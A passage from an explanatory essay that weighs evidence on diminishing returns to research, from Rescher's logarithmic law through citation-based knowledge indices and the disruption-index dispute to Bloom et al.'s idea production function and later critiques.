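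Specialists' judgement could also drift the other way. If they judge the work of their own time more generously than older work, a constant recorded rate of first-rate discoveries hides a real decline, and returns are worse than logarithmic. Without a standard that stays fixed over the decades, a constant rate is weak evidence for any curve. Rescher acknowledged that knowledge is hard to measure, and conceded in the preface to *Epistemetrics* that one could fairly call his treatment of quantities "qualitative in nature".

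### Other slow curves

Even a perfect list of discoveries might not show whether knowledge grows as the logarithm of effort or as a small power of it. Suppose cumulative effort grows 4% a year, so that it rises a hundredfold in about 117 years, and knowledge rises from 100 to 200 over the same period. Halfway through that period, knowledge would be at 150 if it grew logarithmically and at 141 if it grew as effort to the power 0.15. No existing measure of discovery is good enough to detect this difference.

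The two curves separate with another hundredfold increase in effort, which brings knowledge to 300 on the logarithm and 400 on the power law. A third hundredfold increase brings it to 400 and 800. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, knowledge grows linearly under the logarithm and exponentially, but slowly, under the power law. The evidence for diminishing returns is fairly good, since effort has grown enormously and few people claim that major discoveries have kept pace, but there is much weaker evidence that the relationship is logarithmic.

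The choice of unit for measuring progress also matters. In many industries, each doubling of production cuts the cost of the product by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt explains this by supposing that firms learn as they produce and that the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Suppose each breakthrough cuts costs by 10% and each doubling of effort brings two breakthroughs. Ten doublings then bring 20 breakthroughs and lower the cost by 88%. If the doublings come at regular intervals, the number of breakthroughs rises linearly while the cost falls exponentially, so logarithmic returns in discoveries are compatible with exponential improvement in products. This is why comparisons of research effort with progress in computer chips, such as the one in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), can measure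 discovery by percentage changes in transistor size.

### New fields

When one field runs out of easy problems, researchers can open another. Debru (2006), in *Scientific progress: A qualitative view*, gives sleep research as an example. Nathaniel Kleitman and Eugene Aserinsky discovered rapid eye movement (REM) sleep in 1953, and the field grew quickly in the 1960s. By the early 1980s, the leading chemical theory of REM sleep faced difficulties, and some researchers thought the subject was no longer worth pursuing. It revived in the 1990s, mainly because of genetic studies of narcoleptic dogs. Debru compares this history to Rescher's picture of progress, taken from G. M. Dobrov, as S-shaped curves joined end to end.

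New fields help more the faster they appear. Suppose that a field with cumulative effort *R* yields log₂(1 + *R*) units of knowledge. A single field with an effort of 1,023 yields 10 units, while ten fields that split the same effort equally yield about 67. If total effort then doubles, the ten fields yield about 77, but twenty fields would yield about 134, twice as much as before. Returns can therefore be logarithmic within every field and proportional to effort for science as a whole, if new fields open as fast as effort grows and are as rich as the old ones.

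Rescher claimed a constant rate for science as a whole, including its new fields. If he was right, new fields have opened too slowly, or yielded too little, to make up for the decline in the old ones. But if the lists of great discoveries had a fixed number of places, the contribution of new fields would not have shown up in them either. The logarithm is therefore a more reasonable guide for a single mature field than for the whole of science.

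## What do attempts to measure knowledge directly show?

Lists of great discoveries depend on someone's judgement of what is great, so several researchers have looked for measures they can apply in the same way to every decade. Two of these measures, a count of the ideas in paper titles and an index of order in citation networks, rise roughly linearly over time. Part of this linearity may come from how each measure is calculated.

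### Counting the ideas in titles

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, used the titles of 20 million articles to measure the breadth of physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Her program removed general words such as "study" and "method" and split the rest into phrases of up to three words, each standing for a concept. "Mass-energy equivalence" therefore counts separately from "mass" and "energy". For each period, she took samples of 10,000 phrases, each drawn from roughly 3,000 articles, and counted the distinct phrases in each sample. The fixed sample size matters because a larger set of titles would contain more distinct phrases even if the field had not broadened.

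The yearly number of articles rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of distinct phrases rose only by a factor of a few. Output and the range of topics also didn't always change together. Physicists published only a fifth as many articles during the Second World War, but the range of topics didn't shrink. Physics broadened fastest in the 1970s, when its output had stalled. Large teams covered a narrower range of topics than small ones. A sample of physics articles with more than 100 authors each had only 35% of the greatest breadth measured.

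The growth that Milojević describes as on "linear scales" does not follow a single straight line. She identified faster and slower phases by eye, and physics has broadened more slowly since the mid-1980s. Zhang thinks a gradually slowing curve might fit better. The physics curve is also nearly flat in the first decades of the twentieth century, when physicists worked out relativity and quantum mechanics. Milojević attributes this to her physics data, which came only from American journals, while most of the founders of modern physics published in Europe.

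The method is sensitive enough to expose errors in the data. A spike in the phrase count for astronomy in 1963 led her to 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* that a database had filed under the *Astrophysical Journal*. But counting phrases is a crude way to measure knowledge. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) criticises the method for giving minor terms the same weight as major ones.

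Each sample also shows only the range of topics people were writing about at the time, not how much they had learned so far. A field that drops an old topic whenever it takes up a new one would have a flat count, even though its researchers were still learning.

The count also has an upper limit, since a sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. The table shows how much this limit would affect the count if every concept in a field were equally common.

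| Concepts in the field | Distinct phrases expected in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,454 |
| 5,000 | 4,323 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 |
| 20,000 | 7,870 |
| 40,000 | 8,848 |

The first three doublings add about 1,900, 2,000 and 1,500 phrases, so exponential growth in concepts would look almost linear. The true distortion is probably smaller, because real phrases aren't equally common and Milojević found that larger samples behaved similarly. Her results are good evidence that the breadth of science has grown far more slowly than its output, but weaker evidence that this growth has been linear.

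### Order in the citation network

Kang and colleagues instead used citations from 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. Their "knowledge quantification index" treats each publication as a belief and each citation as a sign that one belief derives from another. A set of facts can be described more briefly when its structure is known, and they measure knowledge by how much shorter the description becomes.

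*Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) measures knowledge using entropy, which is roughly the average number of binary digits (bits) needed to pick out one item. It gives an example with four items. Without any structure, the items need the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the Shannon entropy is two bits per item. If the items fall into two pairs, each pair can share its first digit. That leaves six digits to write instead of eight, so the structural entropy is 1.5 bits per item. The paper's index of knowledge is the difference between the two entropies, in this case 0.5 bits.

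In a real network, lines of citation replace the pairs. A paper gets more weight if many later papers descend from it, and each paper divides its weight equally among its references.

Kang and colleagues calculated the index for every year from 1920 for publications and from 1990 for patents. They fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the first 70% of each series and extended both over the remaining 30%. The straight line did better for both. The comparison was slightly unfair to the exponential, though, because they fitted it to the logarithm of the index but scored it on the index itself, and a curve that fits best on one scale usually doesn't fit best on the other.

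Kang and colleagues fitted joined straight segments to the growth of individual fields and found that bends were more likely when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper. They suggest that people believe in exponential growth because they generalise from these bursts of growth. But enough short segments can follow almost any curve, including an exponential one, so every added bend weakens the claim that growth is linear. In the 2021 study, about 13% of 311 fields and subfields, including medicine, biology and nanotechnology, departed far enough from a straight line for Fu and colleagues to call it a boom.

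The physicist Xiangyi Meng, who was not involved in the work, called the linear result "surprising" in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024). He thought growth might turn out to be slightly faster than linear.

The index also depends on how thoroughly databases record citations. The 2021 data have about 14 citations per work in biology and one for every seven works in art. A low score for art might reflect incomplete citation records more than how much art historians know.

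### How much of the line comes from the formula?

The ordinary entropy of *n* items can't exceed log₂ *n*, which is about 20 bits for a million items and 21 for two million. If the number of papers grows exponentially, this ceiling rises only linearly. So an index with such a ceiling could not grow exponentially for long, however fast knowledge grew.

The formula doesn't strictly guarantee that the index stays within the ceiling of log₂ *n*. Both studies divide each paper's weight by the total number of citations, so the weights are shares of a whole and don't grow with the literature. That would guarantee the ceiling if every paper had a single reference. But when papers have several references, the formula splits each paper into a fragment for every line of descent, and there can be many more fragments than papers. The 2024 version of the Shannon term also isn't an ordinary entropy, because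 it weights papers by the references they make but takes the logarithm of the citations they receive.

An example with copied papers shows the problem without relying on a ceiling. If someone duplicated the entire literature, with the same citations inside each copy and none between them, there would be twice as many papers, but nobody would have learned anything. The formula's index would still rise by about one bit, because it would take one more binary digit to say which copy a paper belongs to. If this happened every 15 years, the number of papers would grow exponentially and the index would grow linearly, with no growth in knowledge.

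This means that the index would give roughly a straight line if the literature simply got bigger. It doesn't prove that the observed line is an artefact, because real papers aren't copies and they cite across the whole literature. A fairer test would compare the real index with that of an equally large literature with randomly shuffled citations.

Fu and colleagues derived a different growth law from a model in which new papers prefer to cite papers that already have many citations. If the average paper has *m* references, the index grows as the (*m* + 1)th root of the size of the literature. The index would follow a straight line only if the literature grew polynomially (as a fixed power of time), but Kang and colleagues say it has grown exponentially. With ten references per paper and a literature growing by 5% a year, the index would grow exponentially, by about 0.44% a year. Over fifty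 years it would rise by a quarter and differ from a straight line by less than 1%, which is too little to notice on a graph. The derivation also treats a logarithmic term as constant, so it may not hold over long periods.

### How long conjectures stay open

Kang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use citations. They used a Wikipedia list and expert advice to collect 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, and calculated how long each had gone unproved. They then averaged the times for each year with at least one proof, and the 32 averages showed no significant trend. They took this as a sign that people have been building knowledge at a steady pace.

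A problem about guarding an art gallery took two years to solve, while Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres took 387. The average is 3 years for problems solved in 1990 and 221 years for those solved in 1998. With 32 values this scattered, the tests could easily miss a large change.

Leaving out the conjectures that nobody has proved creates a bias. If mathematicians used to prove every conjecture after 20 years, but now proved half of them after 20 years and the other half never, the average time to proof among the proved conjectures would still be 20 years, and the test would find no change. The omission also makes recent conjectures look easy, because one from 1990 could enter a list compiled in 2020 only if someone proved it within 30 years. Medical researchers handle the same problem by counting patients who are still alive at the end of a trial as having survived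 at least that long, and the same method would work for open conjectures. Kang and colleagues also left out conjectures that turned out to be false, although a disproof adds to knowledge too.

Even an unbiased average wait from conjecture to proof wouldn't measure how fast knowledge grows. If ten times as many mathematicians proved ten times as many conjectures, each after the usual wait, knowledge would grow ten times as fast but the average wait would stay the same. The list contains ten proofs from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and 19 from the 2000s. These counts illustrate how the rate of proofs can change while the average wait stays steady, though the list is too incomplete to show that mathematics sped up.

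### Smaller planets and smaller mammals

Samuel Arbesman's *Quantifying the ease of scientific discovery* (2011) uses size to measure how hard things are to find. People tend to discover large minor planets and large mammals first, so discovery is getting harder as new finds get smaller. Among chemical elements, the heavy ones come last, because physicists have to make them artificially. Arbesman concluded that the ease of discovery declines exponentially.

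Zhang calls it arbitrary to assume that the total amount of knowledge has an upper limit. The assumption seems reasonable for mammals, since there are a limited number of species, but it's much less obvious for science as a whole.

Even if discoveries are getting harder to make, growth in research effort can keep their rate steady. A small find can also be important, since an asteroid's diameter is a poor guide to what astronomers can learn from it.

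### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over the decades. As Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain, their measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its references, as though it had made them unnecessary. The score, called the CD index, is

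CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 6, 4 and 10, the score is 2/20, or 0.1. The maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1.

A paper with no references has no *B* or *R*, so a single citation gives it the maximum score. That score would suit a paper that built on no earlier work, but an ordinary paper also gets it if its references are missing from the database. Suppose 10% of old entries lack references and score 1, while all other papers score 0.02. The average is 0.118. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 2%, the average falls to about 0.04, even though science hasn't changed.

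Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this had happened. Park and his co-authors had included 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in their analysis, but a fault in plotting software left those papers off a graph in the original study. Without them, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank substantially. Holst and colleagues also checked the original documents for a random sample of papers that scored 1 and had no references listed in SciSciNet, a free database. They found references in 93% of them.

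Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet was the problem. It had three times as many entries without references as their own sources. The entries in SciSciNet without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 50 Curious George and Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers that the critics looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the main database in the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

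They also applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for entries without references, to the Web of Science data. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

Both sides could be partly right. Most scores lie close together, so a rise of 0.082 would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. A fall of that size can look minor on a graph that runs up to 1 but be large compared with the usual differences between papers. The reply makes it hard to believe that missing references explain the whole decline, but the critics showed that much of the original curve depended on one extreme group of papers.

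*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then, in their title, the critics claimed only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB (2026), their university in Brussels. In another statement, VUB still says that correcting the data removes almost all of the decline. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging.

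*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 other studies of disruption, the large majority of which report a decline. Some analyse the wording of patents, so missing references can't explain their results. One of these found that the average disruptive potential of American patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. There are exceptions, such as AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014.

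The list is less conclusive than its length suggests. All three researchers behind the 2023 study helped compile it, and many of the studies use the same few databases. The list also includes declines in Japanese woodblock prints, Brazilian dance music, car models and mobile phones. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the decline is real. Alternatively, later items in almost any growing collection may look less original because there are more earlier items for them to resemble.

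The index may also be poor at identifying breakthroughs. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle in the same journal issue and cited each other's papers. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* that these citations alone moved the papers from the top 4% of scores to the bottom 1%. Jens Newig and co-authors found in *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other. For patents, *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that gaps in the records of international citations distort the scores of inventors outside the United States.

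For the growth of knowledge, the number of disruptive papers matters more than the average disruption score. One study in Wu and colleagues' list covers 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020. The share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% to under 20%, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. In 2023, Park and his co-authors also found that this number was stable. If those papers are the breakthroughs, science has been producing them at a roughly constant rate, as Rescher claimed for first-rate discoveries.

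### Conclusions that don't last

None of these measures subtracts a claim that turns out to be wrong. A paper that refutes an earlier one usually cites it, and the citation index counts that citation like any other.

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), Thierry Poynard and colleagues studied revision directly by checking whether doctors still accepted old conclusions about liver disease. This gives a curve of the share of conclusions still accepted over time, much like a survival curve for patients.

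Such a curve matters most if new findings arrive at a constant rate. In a hypothetical field that adds 100 conclusions a year and discards half of what remains of each batch every 40 years, the number of accepted conclusions grows at first but levels off at about 5,800, when researchers are discarding 100 a year. The total number ever discovered still rises by 100 a year. If the number of new conclusions each year instead grows by 5% a year, the accepted total eventually grows by 5% a year too, and is only about a quarter smaller than it would be if every conclusion lasted.

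How long a conclusion survives also depends on how hard people try to refute it. In a neglected field, wrong conclusions can last for decades because nobody checks them, so long survival doesn't necessarily mean the research is reliable. And discarding a conclusion often improves understanding. If a trial shows that a common treatment doesn't work, the number of accepted conclusions might not rise, but doctors have learned something important.

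## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Economists who study research usually measure what discoveries let people do, such as how many transistors fit on a chip, how much wheat grows on an acre, or how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They rarely count the discoveries themselves. With these measures, nobody has to decide which discoveries were great, and the units stay the same from decade to decade. But the measures track technology rather than knowledge, and things other than research can change them.

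### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technological improvement from research effort and the technology that already exists. The usual version is

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research effort per year and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ *L*^λ *A*^(−β), which is easier to interpret. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995.

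The exponent λ determines how much faster research progresses when more people do it at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling them raises the rate by only 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. λ could be above 1 if researchers helped each other enough.

The exponent β measures how much harder research gets as people use up ideas. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is 2, each time *A* doubles, the same number of researchers can achieve only a quarter of the previous growth rate. If β is between 0 and 1, better technology still helps each researcher add more in absolute terms, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate.

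The ratio *r* = λ/β combines the two effects. For each 1% growth in research effort, technology eventually grows by *r*%. If *r* is 0.5, for example, and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by about 2% a year. Economists often focus on *r* because λ and β are hard to estimate separately.

### The logarithmic law in other units

The equation is easiest to solve when λ is 1. Moving every *A* to one side gives *A*^(β−1) d*A* = δ *L* d*t*. Adding up both sides over time gives *A*^β = βδ*C*, where *C* is cumulative effort, provided that *C* includes all the research that produced the existing technology. Therefore

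*A* = (βδ*C*)^(1/β)

Technology (*A*) is proportional to cumulative effort (*C*) raised to the power 1/β, which equals *r* when λ is 1. Taking logarithms gives log *A* = *r* log *C* plus a constant. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies technology by 2^*r*, which adds the same amount to log *A*.

This is Rescher's logarithmic law if one unit of knowledge means a fixed percentage improvement in technology, as in the earlier example of breakthroughs that each cut costs by 10%. Economists commonly define an idea this way. A philosopher who finds that discoveries grow as the logarithm of effort may therefore be describing the same history as an economist who finds that productivity grows as a power of effort.

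If λ isn't 1, each year's effort has to be raised to the power λ before adding up the years. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, technology still ends up growing *r* times as fast.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2, so *r* is 0.5. Suppose also that effort has long grown by 4% a year, so cumulative effort again equals about 26 years of work at today's rate. The table shows what happens if effort keeps growing and if it stays at today's level.

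| Years from now | Technology if effort keeps growing 4% a year | Technology if effort stays constant | Yearly growth with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.67 | 1.71 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 7.11 | 2.20 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 50.5 | 2.95 | 0.2% |

Technology doubles every 35 years if research effort keeps growing, but if effort stays constant, the first doubling takes 78 years and the next takes another 312. Growth then keeps slowing but never stops, as Rescher forecast for science. A sudden jump in effort would speed up growth for a time.

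### Eighteen times the researchers

Many growth models assume that β is 0. The best-known is Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a country that doubles its researchers also doubles its growth rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by measuring research productivity, defined as the percentage growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If β is 0 and λ is 1, research productivity should stay constant.

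They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if employers pay them less.

Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth rate, 35% a year with continuous compounding, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose by a factor of 18 over those years, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

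The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts as chip research. Other industry-wide definitions give falls of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that figure reflects the growth of one company. A bigger worry is that Bloom and colleagues may have missed more research in the early years than in the later ones, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. They tried to prevent this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

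"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the growth of American crop yields with research spending, first on better seeds alone and then on seeds and crop protection together. The table shows the factor by which each changed between 1969 and 2009.

| Crop | Rise in effort (seeds only) | Fall in research productivity | Rise in effort (with crop protection) | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
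| Corn | 23.0 | 52.2 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Soybeans | 23.4 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Cotton | 10.6 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Wheat | 6.1 | 11.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Cotton's figure of 0.6 means that its research productivity rose, the only such case in the table. Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the amount of research this appears to have required varies greatly with how research is defined. Yields also depend on weather, pests and what farmers choose to plant.

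In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications about each disease. Because data on spending for individual diseases are hard to find, they measured research effort by publications, which other studies treat as output. For all cancers, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 when they counted every publication, and by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only clinical trials. For breast cancer, it fell by factors of 8.2 and 22.6.

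The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published trial, compared with just over one in 2006. This measure is rough because it divides one year's gains by the same year's trials, and some of the gains in the 1980s must have come from research done long before.

Bloom and colleagues reported only cases in which they could match research to results, and those may not be typical. Erdil and colleagues point out, for example, that Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but couldn't identify all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

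### The whole economy

Research productivity could fall within every product line without falling overall, because people could keep inventing new kinds of product, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. The argument that new fields can make up for the decline of old ones is similar. To test whether this had happened, Bloom and colleagues looked at total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

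American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has stayed roughly level or slowed. Research productivity, meaning the growth produced per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since slower productivity growth contributes less than a factor of two.

The figures for the whole economy could mislead in the opposite way. If the number of products grew along with the number of researchers, each product might have as many researchers as before and improve just as quickly. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied chips, crops and diseases separately. They found a decline at both levels, so neither explanation can account for all of it. They also found a decline in more than 85% of the firms they examined, although the data on firms were weaker.

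The measure of effort for the whole economy is crude because it includes spending on software, music, books and films, and leaves out research done abroad, which also benefits Americans. Bloom and colleagues argue that reasonable corrections wouldn't change the main result, and a 23-fold rise in effort leaves plenty of room for error.

### A steep fall doesn't mean poor returns

The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips shows that a constant number of researchers can't sustain the growth, but it doesn't show how much technology improves when effort doubles. Whenever technology grows at a constant percentage rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, for any β above 0.

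Dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort gives a rough estimate of *r*. For chips, 35% divided by 6.8% is about 5, so each doubling of cumulative effort multiplied the number of transistors by more than 30. For the four crops together, yields grew by about 1.5% a year. Their *r* was between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the definition of research, so each doubling of effort raised yields by about 15% to 40%.

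Research productivity fell less for wheat than for chips, even though wheat research had much poorer returns. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so quickly because so many people joined it. Chips were useful enough to justify the cost of continuing, even as each advance was harder to make than the last.

### Percentages or fixed amounts?

Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how we measure the size of an idea. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth, so they count an improvement from 100 to 102 as equal to one from 1,000 to 1,020. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

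"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical progress in years of life saved, rather than in percentages as it does elsewhere, because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line, by about 1.8 years a decade in the United States since 1950. In the world's longest-lived country at any given time, women's life expectancy has risen by 2.4 years a decade since 1840. Using percentages for medicine as well would have made the decline in research productivity look slightly steeper.

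The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that total factor productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If a country's productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% when it reaches 200. The growth rate keeps falling even though the yearly gain stays the same.

Philippon's finding makes the slowdown in percentage growth less puzzling, but research productivity still falls when gains are measured in absolute terms. If total factor productivity tripled while research productivity fell 41-fold in percentage terms, the absolute gain per researcher would still have fallen about 14-fold.

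If technology (*A*) rises in a straight line while effort grows exponentially, then *A* rises in proportion to the logarithm of cumulative effort. This is a stricter law than the one economists usually use, in which log *A* rises in proportion to that logarithm. The idea production function can't produce the stricter law in the long run if λ and β are constant and positive, because technology would eventually grow exponentially at *r* times the growth rate of effort. The two laws give similar forecasts for the next decade or two but very different ones for the next century.

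### More patents for the money

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from growth instead of measuring ideas directly. In a hypothetical example from the magazine *Asterisk*, seed companies develop better varieties but farmers don't buy them, so yields stagnate and research looks unproductive.

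Fort and colleagues linked patents to census records for every private American firm with employees, and studied research and growth separately from 1977 to 2021. Their data reproduce the original puzzle, in which research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose overall. They fell among publicly traded companies, which earlier researchers had often studied.

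They also estimated how many more patents a firm obtained when it spent more on research. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its spending by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it could expect 4.7% more. These are correlations and don't prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents, but it's hard to see why the correlation would strengthen if ideas were running out. Fort and colleagues also take the stronger correlation as indirect evidence against Philippon's view that ideas grow linearly.

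The extra patents don't seem to be trivial. Citations by other firms also rose relative to spending, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. According to Asterisk's description of a 2025 version of the study, firms produced three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977.

Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this relationship didn't weaken over time. Growth that patents didn't explain fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas are as available as ever and that something else is holding back growth.

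Asterisk attributes slower productivity growth to markets. Productivity in the whole economy rises when better firms take business from worse ones, and the magazine cites evidence that this now happens less. The stock market also puts a lower value on the average patent than it used to. Asterisk acknowledges that nobody knows why markets would have become worse at rewarding good firms.

Fort and colleagues also raise the possibility that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, an idea would contribute less to the economy than it used to, even if the firm that patented it gained just as much. This explanation would be closer to the original claim than the title of their study suggests.

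### Do patents measure ideas?

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Unpatented ideas could be more important for growth and could be getting harder to find. This limitation matters even more for scientific knowledge, since theorems and explanations of diseases aren't normally patented.

The mix of industries that patent has also changed. Manufacturers obtained most American patents in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s, and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%. Firms in information, management and professional services produced 66% of the breakthroughs by the 2010s. A software patent may not represent the same amount of progress as one on a chemical process. Erdil and colleagues also warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Fort and colleagues adjust for changes that affect all firms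 in a given period, but this wouldn't remove the effect of a change that applied only to some industries.

The two studies also measure research productivity differently. Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage growth of technology by research effort, while Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research effort. Suppose that 1,000 researchers add 100 patents in a year to a stock of 1,000, and that later 1,000 researchers add 150 in a year to a stock of 3,000. Ideas have become easier to find by Fort and colleagues' measure, because the number of patents per researcher has risen by half, but harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' measure, because the stock now grows by 5% a year instead of 10%.

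The steady relationship between patents and firms' growth is ambiguous in the same way. Fort and colleagues compare percentage growth in sales per worker with percentage growth in a firm's stock of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to grow its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100. So the relationship could stay the same even if each new patent contributes less to growth.

Spending tripled, so if every patent raised productivity by the same percentage, even a constant number of patents per dollar would have tripled the growth rate. Growth rose by much less than that, so either the average patent now adds less to productivity across the economy, or other forces have cancelled out most of the effect. The patent data are good evidence against the idea that firms get less and less from their research laboratories, but they can't show that a constant number of researchers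 could sustain exponential growth.

### Less able researchers

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) offer an explanation based mainly on the ability of researchers rather than the supply of ideas. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people became researchers first, this expansion must have lowered researchers' average ability.

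Nobody measured researchers' ability consistently over that period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. People who left research for other work had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than average. Earnings also became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as one would expect if colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu estimated from these patterns that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In a July 2026 appendix, they put the fall at 52.6% by 2021.

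Almost all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research has fallen, which slightly raised the average. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for falling talent by dividing spending by graduates' earnings. This corrects for researchers becoming less able than other graduates, but not for graduates in general becoming less able. They mention this weakness in a footnote.

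The appendix includes more direct evidence. Young American scientists and engineers had lower test scores in a survey that began in 1997 than in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such drop. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors might have been less experienced rather than less able.

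Research productivity in the American economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. A halving of researchers' ability would explain a factor of about two, leaving a factor of about four unexplained. Earnings are also an imperfect guide to ability, since some of the best researchers accept lower pay for work they enjoy.

The explanation matters more for forecasts than for history. The share of workers in research can't rise forever, and when it stops rising, average ability should stop falling. Researchers who attribute the whole decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find will overestimate β and predict too little growth. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that correcting this mistake makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as fast in a common type of growth model. In Charles Jones's model, the correction adds 0.5 percentage points a year, which implies a rise from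 about 0.6% to 1.1%. Even then, growth requires the number of workers to keep increasing.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that research gets harder because researchers must learn more before they can contribute anything new. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary of his evidence, the age at which inventors get their first patent has risen, and research teams have grown. This "burden of knowledge" could slow progress even if as many good ideas remained as ever.

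Researchers who start contributing at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65 lose an eighth of their working lives, so the lost time alone can't explain much. Most of any large effect would have to come from specialisation. When nobody can master a whole subject, people who know different parts of it have to work together, and a project that once needed one researcher may need five.

Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) report that teams produce 80% of American patents, up from 45% in 1976. They attribute other changes in the market for inventors to a rise in the productivity of teams relative to people working alone. Researchers may therefore work in teams because teams have become more productive, not only because subjects have become harder.

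The burden of knowledge is also easier to reduce than a shortage of ideas. Better textbooks could shorten training, and a new theory can replace many separate facts that students once had to memorise. Neither would help if researchers had already made most of the possible discoveries.

### Combining old ideas

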